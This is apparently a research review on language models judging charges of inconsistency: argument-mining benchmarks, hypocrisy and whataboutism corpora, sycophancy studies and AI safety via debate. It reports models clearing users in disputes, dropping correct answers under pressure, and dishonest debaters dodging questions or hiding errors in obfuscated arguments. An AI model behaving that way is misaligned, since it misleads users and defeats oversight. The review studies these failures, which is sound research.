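*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two of these collections. UKP has more than 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, such as abortion and nuclear energy, and Args.me has arguments from debate websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly labeled 78.0 percent of a UKP sample and 91.9 percent of an Args.me sample. Always choosing the most common label would score about 56 percent on UKP and 61 percent on Args.me. Asking the same question in four wordings and taking a vote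 raised the score of a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to 82.1 percent on UKP, slightly above GPT-5.2 with the same method. The models still had trouble with implied criticism.

These labels record only which side of a debate an argument is on. "Nuclear plants emit little carbon" and "nuclear waste stays dangerous for centuries" get opposite labels, but both are true and many people believe both.

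*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real disputes, because its models had to find the claims in a conversation and then link them. The paper uses three collections of dialogue. QT30 comes from the BBC debate program Question Time, US2016reddit from Reddit reactions to the 2016 American presidential debates, and RIP1 from people solving a mystery game together. The DialAM-2024 competition had already used QT30, with programs labeling the links between statements as inference, conflict or rephrasing. Bhargava and colleagues relabeled inference as support and conflict as attack, and left out rephrasing.

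| Collection | Size | Labels | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | Over 25,000 sentences | For, against, no argument | 82.1% correct (gpt-oss-120b, voting) |
| Args.me | 47,992 arguments | For, against | 92.4% correct (GPT-5.2, voting) |
| QT30 | 168 test conversations | Support, attack | 44% precision, 22% recall |
| US2016reddit | 152 conversations | Support, attack | 41% precision, 17% recall |
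| RIP1 | 79 conversations | Support, attack | 27% precision, 8% recall |

The last three rows are for Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, with five worked examples in its prompt. In every collection, it found fewer than a quarter of the links between claims. But when the models paired the right two claims, they almost always recognized support and were good at recognizing attacks. So the main difficulty was identifying which claims were linked.

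*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that the main difficulty is instead locating the claims in the text. The two findings are compatible because that system had to match the exact boundaries of each claim, while Bhargava and colleagues accepted a claim if at least half of it overlapped.

The models in the dialogue test were small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the leading models would probably score much higher. But the tested models mostly linked adjacent claims, while about a quarter of the links in the Reddit and mystery-game conversations join claims at least three sentences apart. This matters for charges of inconsistency because accusers often compare remarks a politician made months apart.

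*The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) created its "neutral" examples by pairing claims from the same text that annotators had not connected. That is a reasonable way to teach a program which claims are unrelated, but it doesn't show that the claims are compatible, because the annotators never checked whether one person could hold both.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest benchmark, assembled from 33 datasets. Its 46 tasks include labeling support and attack, detecting fallacies and writing counterarguments. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best of 11 models, with an average F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.60 on the argument mining tasks when given four examples. None of the tasks involves judging whether one person could consistently hold two positions.

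One task tests whether models can identify *ad hominem* arguments, which attack the person instead of what they said. GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 on this without extra training. But some researchers classify accusations of hypocrisy as a kind of ad hominem fallacy, and a model that learns this may reject a fair accusation because of its form. A model may also make the opposite mistake and accept an unfair accusation because it reacts to the word "not".

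### Accusations of hypocrisy about the climate

In *A Few Hypocrites*, Corral, Green and colleagues (2024) study accusations of hypocrisy as a separate topic. Their Climate Hypocrisy Accusation Corpus contains 420 comments from Reddit discussions about sustainability in Europe. They drew half of their sample from comments containing a word like "hypocrite" or "hypocrisy", because such accusations are otherwise rare.

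Six researchers did the labeling, with three labels per comment. They counted a comment as an accusation if it called someone a hypocrite, pointed out a clash between someone's actions and stated values, or hinted at one with a device like a rhetorical question. They then divided the accusations into two types:

- *Personal* hypocrisy is a gap between private behavior and professed beliefs, such as eating beef while claiming to care about the climate.
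- *Political* hypocrisy is a gap between professed beliefs and policy or political action. It also covers clashes between two policy positions.

Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.51. A majority agreed on a label for 293 comments. Of these, 221 made no accusation, 35 alleged personal hypocrisy, 35 alleged political hypocrisy and 2 made an accusation that fit neither type.

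Corral and colleagues gave three models six examples each and tested them on these 293 comments. The counts below are calculated from their published results.

| Model | Accusations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 221) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67 | 58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 12 | 0.51 |

Corral and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama 3 are considerably better than GPT-3.5, but the newer models' higher average F1 depends on a label with only two comments. The average gives all four labels equal weight, and GPT-3.5 got both of those comments wrong, while the newer models each got one right. Without that label, all three models average about 0.67 or 0.68. They are also nearly tied at telling accusations from other comments, with an MCC of about 0.6 each. GPT-4o and Llama 3 labeled more comments as accusations, so they missed fewer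 accusations but raised more false alarms.

Many of the false alarms came from comments that mention hypocrisy without accusing anyone of it. GPT-4o had 59 false alarms, and 37 of those comments contained a word like "hypocrite". One commenter wrote, "By that logic basically everyone who wants to stop climate change is a hypocrite." The annotators read this as mocking someone else's accusation, but GPT-4o labeled it an accusation of personal hypocrisy.

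These models are old, and a current one would probably handle sarcasm better. But even a perfect score would only show that a model can recognize an accusation. The researchers' example of political hypocrisy is "You talk about the importance of climate change but oppose nuclear power." That comment gets the same label whether its target opposes every practical source of clean energy or just thinks wind and solar power are cheaper, in which case the conflict is only apparent.

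### What one comment would need

One comment in the corpus calls James Shaw, a former climate change minister of New Zealand, "the biggest hypocrite out there when it comes to travel." The annotators labeled the comment personal hypocrisy, but GPT-4o labeled it political. Annotators would have to record much more to judge whether the accusation is justified.

| Further label | What the annotator would record here |
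|---|---|
| Position | None stated. Someone would have to find what Shaw said about travel. |
| Conduct | "Travel", with no particular trip |
| Background assumption | That what he said applies to the kind of trips he took |
| Possible distinction | Trips that the job required, as opposed to trips he could have skipped |
| Use of the charge | To predict that he won't give a realistic response |
| Verdict | Can't tell from the comment |

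The last two labels are separate because a charge can be true without supporting the conclusion the accuser draws from it. Suppose Shaw had told people to avoid unnecessary flights and then taken some himself. That might be a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it would give us little reason to doubt that his answer to a question about climate policy was realistic.

Annotators need a "can't tell" label, just as RefNLI needed an "ambiguous" one, because short comments often don't establish the facts. Better still, annotators could also read the relevant speeches and travel records, even if this meant labeling far fewer comments.

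### Comments that ask "what about?"

*Whataboutism* means answering a criticism by pointing to something else, often a fault on the critic's own side. Phi, Salek Faramarzi and colleagues (2024), in *Paying Attention to Deflections*, collected 1,642 YouTube comments on 17 videos and 1,202 replies on Twitter, all on divisive topics. Three annotators read the Twitter threads or watched the videos in full before marking each comment as whataboutism or not. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.65 for YouTube and 0.75 for Twitter, higher than for the climate comments.

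Their best program, a small model that compares each comment with others from the same discussion, scored an F1 of 0.58 on YouTube and 0.75 on Twitter in the best of 50 training runs. Its averages were 0.52 and 0.71, and an ordinary fine-tuned model also scored 0.71 on Twitter. They also tried GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, the best of which reached 0.65 on Twitter. GPT-3.5 did well on textbook cases but struggled when people phrased the same argument differently. There seems to be no published test of newer models on these comments.

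The whataboutism label again doesn't show whether a comment is fair. Under a video in which an analyst argued that Russia knew it wasn't winning in Ukraine, one commenter replied that bombing buildings four miles from the center of Kyiv "doesn't sound like losing". The annotators marked this as whataboutism, although it is evidence, strong or weak, against what the analyst said. Another commenter answered a tweet by Ukraine's president about Russian war crimes by alleging Ukrainian ones, and added that all war crimes need prosecuting. Phi and colleagues classify this as whataboutism, a change of topic and a "you too" argument. None of these labels depends on whether the allegations are true, or on whether the president had ever opposed prosecuting Ukrainian war crimes.

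### When "you too" is a fair reply

Logic textbooks traditionally list *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") as a fallacy. It means rejecting advice because the person giving it doesn't follow it. Philosophers disagree about how far this label applies to whataboutism.

Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, argues that most whataboutisms are bad arguments but some are good. In her first example, a father tells Billy to tidy his room before football practice. Billy objects that his brother Bobby's room is just as messy, and that Bobby has already gone out. Bowell accepts that this is unfair if the rooms are equally untidy and only Billy has to tidy up. Billy's mistake is to conclude from this that he doesn't have to tidy his room.

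In another example, a manager asks Taylor to work over the weekend but doesn't ask Rowan, who has a hockey final. The manager assumes Rowan's plans matter more than any Taylor may have. Bowell thinks this unfairness does seem to override any obligation Taylor has to work.

Bowell says that the context decides whether unfairness cancels a duty. The reason for each duty may explain the difference between these two cases. Billy should tidy his room because it is a mess, which is true whatever Bobby does. Taylor's weekend work is a burden that one of several people could take on, so whether Taylor should do it depends partly on how the manager treats the others. The same distinction applies to another of Bowell's examples, in which a government answers criticism of its climate record by pointing to a country that emits more. The other country's emissions don't improve this government's record,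 but they matter when countries negotiate how to share the cuts.

Bowell says a comparison is good only if the other case is sufficiently similar to the one under discussion, or better or worse in a way that matters. She approves of a writer who asked why New Zealand had welcomed Ukrainian refugees but not others fleeing violence. The comparison exposes a bias, and the writer concludes that the country should do more for the others. The same comparison would be a poor argument for doing less for Ukrainians.

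In *What About Whataboutism?*, Casey and Aikin (2024) reply that accounts like Bowell's concentrate too much on inconsistency and on fallacies that already have names. Some "what about" questions don't accuse anyone. For example, when Tamir suggests buying a dishwasher, Ronda asks about the cost and the heat in the apartment to check whether the two of them have considered everything that matters. Casey and Aikin call this a *meta-argument*, an argument about an argument. It becomes a fallacy when the new considerations are irrelevant or don't improve the discussion. Ronda could keep asking about the noise, the water, the residue on the glasses and so on, until the number of questions alone made a good plan look bad.

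They also describe a case in which Analisa criticizes how another country treats LGBTQ people, and Barron responds by asking about America's killing of foreign leaders. Barron may be right that both are wrong. But they argue that he mistakenly treats all moral criticism as a ranking of wrongs, when Analisa is considering one wrong on its own merits.

A defender of Bowell could answer that Casey and Aikin don't explain the hardest part, which is how to tell which comparisons are relevant. Relevance seems to depend on exactly what the first speaker claimed. If Analisa had said that the other country is worse than the United States, Barron's question would be fair. If she had said that she boycotts every government that violates human rights, it would be fair to ask whether she boycotts her own. But she only said that one country treats some people badly, so she can agree with Barron about the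 killings and keep her criticism.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Bowell's test of similarity suits questions that allege a double standard, and Casey and Aikin are right that many questions don't. A model that treats Ronda's question about cost as a charge of inconsistency has misread the question before evaluating it.

### Checking a charge before accepting or rejecting it

These disputes, and the errors that models made on the climate comments, suggest what a model should check:

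1. Is the writer making the charge, or reporting or mocking someone else's?
2. Does one person or organization hold both positions? A charge against "the left" or "the media" often combines the views of different people.
3. Did the target really say the one thing and say or do the other? If the model has no evidence, it should say what evidence is missing.
4. What background assumption connects the two, and does the target accept it?
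5. Is there a relevant difference between the cases that the target would also accept elsewhere?
6. What does the accuser infer from the inconsistency? It may show that the target should treat two cases alike without showing which way to change.

Bowell's two stories would make good test items for the last two checks, because a small change in the facts changes the answer. A model would read two versions of each story and say, for each version, whether there is a double standard and whether it gives Billy or Taylor a good reason to refuse.

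| Added fact | Double standard? | Good reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Bobby never has to tidy his room | Yes | No |
| Bobby has agreed to tidy his room when he gets home | No | No |
| The manager assumes that Taylor's plans don't matter | Yes | Yes |
| Rowan missed a match to work an earlier weekend | No | No |

A model that dismisses every "you too" as a fallacy would answer "no" throughout and get only the second and fourth rows right. One that accepts every such charge would get only the third row right. To get the first row right, a model has to recognize both that Billy's complaint is fair and that he should still tidy his room.

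## Checking whether the verdict follows the accuser

A model that judges charges of inconsistency well when nobody takes sides may do worse when the user has a stake in the answer. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with the user beyond what the evidence warrants. With charges of inconsistency, agreeing with the user can mean different verdicts:

- The user accuses someone else ("My senator is contradicting herself"). Agreeing means finding a conflict.
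- The user reports being accused ("My sister says I'm a hypocrite"). Agreeing usually means finding no conflict.
- The user accuses the model ("You just contradicted yourself"). Agreeing means admitting a conflict between the model's own answers.

No published study seems to compare genuine with apparent conflicts while varying who makes the accusation, or to test how models respond to a false charge of self-contradiction. The closest evidence comes from studies of disputes between people, matters of opinion, and users who wrongly tell a model it has made a mistake.

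### One side of a quarrel

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the poster is at fault. Posters have often just been called selfish or unfair, so their situation is fairly close to that of a user who reports being accused. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had found the poster at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51 percent of cases.

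In another part of the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the other model.

The 51 percent could just mean that models are more lenient than Reddit. To check for this, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents models with both sides of each dispute. It uses 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, each paired with a GPT-4o rewrite from the other party's point of view. The paper calls it *moral sycophancy* when a model clears both narrators. The 11 models in this test did so in 48 percent of disputes on average, ranging from 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent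 for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 did so in 22 percent.

Even this doesn't show that the models were siding with the user. A model that cleared 70 percent of narrators at random would clear both narrators in 49 percent of disputes. It would also blame both in 9 percent, but the moral sycophancy score doesn't count those cases.

The two narrators also slant their accounts, so each verdict may be fair to the story as told. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute, the rates changed little. GPT-4o's fell from 40 to 35 percent and Llama 3 8B's from 68 to 64 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67 to 68 percent. For these three models, most of the effect therefore seems to come from how the story is told or from general leniency, rather than from the user being the narrator.

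Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the disputes. They ran it through both the programming interface (API) that most researchers use and the chat websites that most other people use.

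| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Klem and Peters can't say which feature of the websites caused the differences. But the differences are large enough that an API test of accusations might be a poor guide to what users see.

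### The user's opinion and nationality

The closest studies on charges against a third party vary what the user thinks or where the user comes from. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics by having the user take opposite positions in separate conversations. On seven topics, the model mostly agreed with both positions, with an average agreement of 93 percent. For example, it agreed that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats.

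Testing both positions also showed that the model was not being sycophantic when it agreed 90 percent of the time with users who said books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it had a steady preference for books. Similarly, a model that accepts 90 percent of users' charges against a senator might be following the users or might be right about the senator. Researchers can find out which by having other users defend the same senator.

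The model was small and old, and the prompt told it to act as a friend in a casual chat, which encourages agreement. Even so, it accepted plainly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6 percent of the time.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect of nationality. They asked seven open-weight models legal questions about imaginary attacks by one country on another, and introduced the user as a law student from either the attacking country or the target. On a scale from −1 (always shifting away from the user's country) to 1 (always shifting toward it), the models scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Only the highest score, from Qwen3.5-397B, was statistically significant. Stating one's nationality is a much weaker hint than accusing someone outright.

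The sentence about nationality changed the answers, but often in no consistent direction. MiniMax-M2.7 shifted toward the user's country in 33 percent of comparisons and away from it in 23 percent, so counting all changed answers would exaggerate sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) proposes a score with this problem. It averages how often a model's answers to the same situation switch between sycophantic and non-sycophantic when the user's social cues change, so a model whose answers vary at random would also score high. A test of accusations should record which way each verdict moved.

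### Accusations against the model

The largest relevant study of users who challenge a model is *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026). Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues recorded 14 models' answers to 210 questions on subjects like health, law and history. They then challenged each answer with set phrases such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed", and collected 32,340 replies.

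The models kept their claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent and replaced it with another in 1.5 percent. The share of dropped claims ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for the small DeepSeek 7B.

Apologies were a poor guide to whether a model had changed its position. The models apologized in 33 percent of replies. They kept their claim unchanged in 59 percent of the replies with an apology and 68 percent of those without one. They apologized more often when the user was harsher, in 22.5 percent of replies to mild challenges and 42.4 percent of replies to strong ones. So a researcher who counted "I'm sorry, you're right" as accepting a charge would often be wrong.

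On the factual questions, about 96 percent of the models' first answers were correct, so nearly all the challenges to them were false accusations of error. But none of the set phrases was an accusation of self-contradiction. The study also provides little evidence about whether models admit real mistakes, because so few first answers were wrong. A model that never changed its answers would still have scored about 96 percent on those questions.

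*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models would keep defending an assigned side of a debate question, as instructed, while the user objected four times in identical words without giving a reason. Out of a possible 5 turns, Qwen2.5 7B held its side for an average of 0.83, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 4.47 and OpenAI's o3-mini for 4.97. Telling Qwen to argue as a third person named Andrew raised its average to 4.02.

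The user offered no arguments, so the models had no new evidence to respond to. But because the researchers had assigned the positions, a model that gave in to the user was failing to follow an instruction and not necessarily abandoning its own conclusion.

A charge of self-contradiction is easier to check than most charges of error, because both statements are in the conversation. Researchers can also write the model's earlier answers and plant a conflict in them. *RankJudge* (2026), a program that generates test conversations, does this by instructing an assistant to subtly contradict an earlier answer. One suggested change is from "primary factor" to "one of several factors". But a primary factor can be one of several, so a user who called these descriptions contradictory would be making a false accusation.

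A better test would include both real and apparent contradictions. Suppose the model first writes that fuel prices were the main cause of a strike. In one conversation it later calls them "one of several causes", which is consistent with its first claim, and in another it calls them "a minor cause", which is not. If the user accuses the model of contradicting itself in both conversations, the model should accept the accusation only in the second.

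### When giving way is reasonable

People who are unsure of an answer often defer to someone who seems sure, which can be sensible. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* that research on sycophancy overlooks this. To estimate how certain a model was, they asked it the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied. They then had a user suggest a new option, which was always wrong, and recorded how often the model switched.

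| Subject | Switched when the answer never varied | Switched when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

These are averages over seven models. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where it switched 7 percent of the time when certain and 77 percent when uncertain. GPT-5.4's switching rate on the same questions rose from 5.5 to 21.9 percent.

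Guo and colleagues are right that uncertainty matters and that a single switch rate hides it. But models also switched in 10 to 29 percent of cases where they had given the same answer every time, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Even when a model is uncertain, switching is reasonable only if the user's opinion is evidence.

For a charge of inconsistency, Bayes' rule shows how much a model should change its mind:

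$$\text{odds after the charge} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{charge} \mid \text{genuine conflict})}{P(\text{charge} \mid \text{apparent conflict})}$$

Suppose people are twice as likely to accuse someone of inconsistency when the conflict is genuine as when it is only apparent. After seeing the accusation, a model that thought a genuine conflict 50 percent likely should raise its estimate to 67 percent. A model that thought it 5 percent likely should raise its estimate to just under 10 percent and still answer that the positions are compatible. So a reasonable model sometimes changes its verdict in close cases and rarely in clear ones.

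Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a response sycophantic only if the user expresses a view, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response worse, such as less grounded in evidence or less critical of assumptions. A model that changes its answer because of new evidence isn't sycophantic by this definition.

A test can separate reasonable deference from sycophancy in several ways. Researchers can first ask a neutral question about each pair many times, then report changed verdicts separately for pairs on which the model always gave the same answer. They can also choose at random which pairs come with an accusation and tell the model so, which removes any reason to treat the accusation as evidence. And they can compare bare accusations with ones that give a reason, which should persuade the model if it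 is sound but not if it is irrelevant.

The last comparison matters because a model can avoid sycophancy by ignoring the user completely. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires that a model's answers stay the same when only the pressure changes (*pressure independence*) and that they respond to the evidence (*evidence responsiveness*). A model that called every pair of positions compatible would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

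### A crossed test

Researchers can test both requirements by starting with matched pairs like the free-speech item, in which one clause turns an apparent conflict into a real one. They then vary who holds the positions and whether anyone accuses the holder of inconsistency.

| Whose positions | Neutral wording | Accusing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's | "Dana holds both of these views." | "Dana is contradicting herself." |
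| The user's | "I hold both of these views." | "Dana says I'm contradicting myself." |
| The model's | "You gave both of these answers." | "You are contradicting yourself." |

Every prompt would show the two positions and end with the same question, whether one person could consistently hold both. With 200 matched items, each in a genuine and an apparent version, the six wordings would give 2,400 answers per model. The neutral column has three versions because a model may judge the user's views, or its own, more leniently even without an accusation.

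The middle row, where the user is the one accused, helps identify the cause of any shift. A model that sides with the user should report fewer conflicts in that row, while a model that reacts to the word "contradicting" should report more in all three. If a model does both, the effects could cancel out in the middle row. Adding a version in which a stranger accuses Dana and the user has no opinion would help separate them. If the verdict shifts as much for the stranger as for the user, the model is following the accusation rather than the user.

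Each accusation also needs several phrasings. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) pressured models that work with images and text. A flat statement produced sycophantic answers 58 percent of the time, an appeal to authority 45 percent and social pressure 40 percent. The ranking of the weakest kinds of pressure changed when the researchers reworded them, so a result from a single phrasing may not hold for others.

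For the model's own answers, graders should score the verdict and ignore any apology. If the model reports a conflict, it should also identify which of the two answers it is withdrawing.

### Readiness to accuse and ability to discriminate

An accusation could make a model more likely to answer "conflict", or worse at telling genuine conflicts from apparent ones. *Signal detection theory* separates these two effects. In this theory, each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for a conflict, and the model answers "conflict" when the evidence passes a threshold. The *sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how far apart genuine and apparent conflicts are on the scale of evidence. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold.

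*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(FA)\right)$$

$H$ is the hit rate (recall), and $FA$ is the false-alarm rate on apparent conflicts. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$. A positive criterion means the model is biased against answering "conflict", and a negative one means it is biased toward that answer.

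The table shows invented results for one model under three wordings, and for a second model trained to resist pressure.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| The user accuses someone else | 92% | 45% | 1.53 | −0.64 |
| The user reports being accused | 62% | 9% | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| The user accuses someone else, resistant model | 55% | 6% | 1.68 | 0.71 |

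For the second row, $z(0.92) = 1.405$ and $z(0.45) = -0.126$. The sensitivity is their difference, 1.53, and the criterion is minus half their sum, −0.64.

When the user accuses someone else, the model catches more genuine conflicts, but its false alarms more than double. If half the pairs are genuine conflicts, its accuracy falls from 80 to 73.5 percent. Nearly all of this drop comes from the lower criterion rather than a loss of ability. If the criterion had moved to −0.64 with sensitivity still at 1.68, the model would have had 93 percent hits and 42 percent false alarms, almost the same as in the table. If only sensitivity had fallen, it would have had 78 percent hits and 22 percent false alarms.

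The model can still tell the two kinds of conflict apart almost as well as before, but it now needs less evidence to call something a conflict. Raising its threshold would undo most of the damage, whereas no threshold would have helped if the model had lost its ability to tell them apart.

The 0.15 fall in sensitivity may be noise. With 200 genuine and 200 apparent conflicts per wording, the standard error of the difference in $d'$ is about 0.21 if the answers are independent. The shift in the criterion, however, is about six times its standard error.

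These numbers also show when the shift would be reasonable. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is

$$c = -\frac{\ln(\text{odds of a genuine conflict})}{d'}$$

A criterion of 0 is therefore best when genuine and apparent conflicts are equally common. With a sensitivity of 1.53, a criterion of −0.64 is best when genuine conflicts are about 2.7 times as common as apparent ones. The shift would make sense if people's accusations were right that often, but in the crossed test they are right only half the time, so the shift makes the model less accurate.

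Real models seem to fit this theory fairly well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers tried to make models more or less willing to give a particular answer. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to move in either direction, the criterion shifted reliably every time, but sensitivity did so in only 3. Across all 72 comparisons, however, sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The study didn't test accusations, so an accusation might reduce sensitivity more than the invented example suggests.

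The formulas don't work for rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent, where $z$ is infinite. A strong model may make no mistakes on easy items, so the test needs some items hard enough to produce both kinds of error.

### Models that resist too much

The last row of the invented table shows the opposite failure. The resistant model raises false alarms on only 6 percent of apparent conflicts, so it would score very well on a test made up of false accusations. But it also rejects 45 percent of sound charges. Its sensitivity is the same as the first model's under neutral wording, so the training has only made it harder to persuade, whether or not the user is right, without improving its judgment.

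Buchan steered the internal activations of Llama 3 8B to make it disagree more. On the topics where it had agreed with both sides, its agreement fell by 89 percent. But its agreement with true statements also fell, by 20 percent, and it became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round. A test that included only false statements would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with those even before the steering.

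Instructions can have the same effect. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped supporting users even when support was appropriate. Even with "when it is appropriate to do so" added, models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every question or to hardly any.

A model that resists challenges too much is especially unhelpful when the user has found a real contradiction. If it defends both answers, the user can't tell which one to rely on and may drop a correct objection.

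### How people judge their own side

People are also biased when they judge charges of inconsistency. During the 2004 American presidential election, Westen, Blagov and colleagues showed 15 committed Democrats and 15 committed Republicans apparent contradictions by George W. Bush, John Kerry and politically neutral figures. Each group saw more contradiction in the opposing candidate than in its own, while the two groups hardly differed about the neutral figures (*Neural Bases of Motivated Reasoning*, 2006).

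Both groups read the same material, so the items can't explain the difference. But the study had no matched set of clearly compatible positions, so it can't show whether partisans have a lower threshold for calling opponents inconsistent or are worse at judging them. Supporters are also more likely to know of a distinction their candidate has drawn, which may explain some of the difference.

Partisans may also be quicker to accept an excuse for their own side. People generally see less hypocrisy when someone behaves badly first and preaches afterward, perhaps because that person may have changed their mind. In a 2014 paper, Barden, Rucker and colleagues found that people make this allowance more for members of their own group than for outsiders.

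A sycophantic model's bias depends on who is asking, unlike a partisan's, which depends on who is accused. A Democrat and a Republican who ask a partisan friend about the same senator will get the same biased answer, but a sycophantic model may tell each of them that they are right.

A model could be biased about both the accuser and the accused. In the main part of their study, Abboud and colleagues swapped the attacking and target countries and kept everything else the same. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. In the crossed test, researchers could likewise swap the accused person's party. Doing this for every item would double the number of answers to 4,800 per model, but it would show whether a verdict depends on the accuser, the accused or both.

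## Using the model as debater or judge in AI debate

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works badly when the raters can't tell whether an answer is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue about a question in short statements while a human judges which one gave the most true and useful information. In later versions the judge is often a weaker model. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than truths. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that can take far too long to solve directly.

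Contradictions matter a great deal in AI debate because a judge can often recognize one without knowing the subject. A judge who knows no physics can't check a claim about buoyancy, but can see that a debater who said the water level would rise and later said it would stay the same must have been wrong at least once. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a broader hope that a judge can sometimes rely on an argument's logical structure when its content is too difficult. But the judge still has to know whether a word means the same thing each time, and that may take the subject knowledge the judge lacks.

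### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI in late 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. They used short but tricky physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

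Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. Barnes and colleagues therefore had debaters break their arguments into short claims, limited each whole argument to 250 characters, and made each new round about one disputed claim. But nobody could define their terms in so little space.

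Suppose a debater argues that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not increase, so the spill doesn't follow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Neither meaning makes the whole argument work, but the debater can still defend each step by choosing the meaning that makes that step true.

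Asking the debater what "the iceberg" means doesn't help much if the debater already knows which step is under attack. In *cross-examination*, the question goes to a copy of the debater from just after the original statement. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit it.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right but 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. When the copy answers that "between" means greater than 5, the opponent knows to attack the second count. If copies contradict each other or refuse to answer, the opponent can show that to the judge.

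In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems that is at least as large and is thought to contain harder ones. Barnes and colleagues also thought cross-examination helped in practice, though they don't report success rates with and without it.

One of their rules lets the opponent ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, which could hurt honest debaters. If an honest copy has a 5 percent chance of wording an answer so that it looks inconsistent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten answers will. Showing the judge all ten would mostly fix this, since one odd answer among nine clear ones looks like a slip.

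Cross-examination also can't expose a contradiction that nobody can locate. *Debate update*, a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes *obfuscated arguments*, which are so long that neither debater knows which step is wrong, even though both know the conclusion is. In a simplified example, a dishonest debater claims that a huge number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has prime factors, so one of the claims must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since worked on *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol meant to avoid this problem. It depends on the conclusion not being too sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities of the steps.

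### When the judge misreads a distinction

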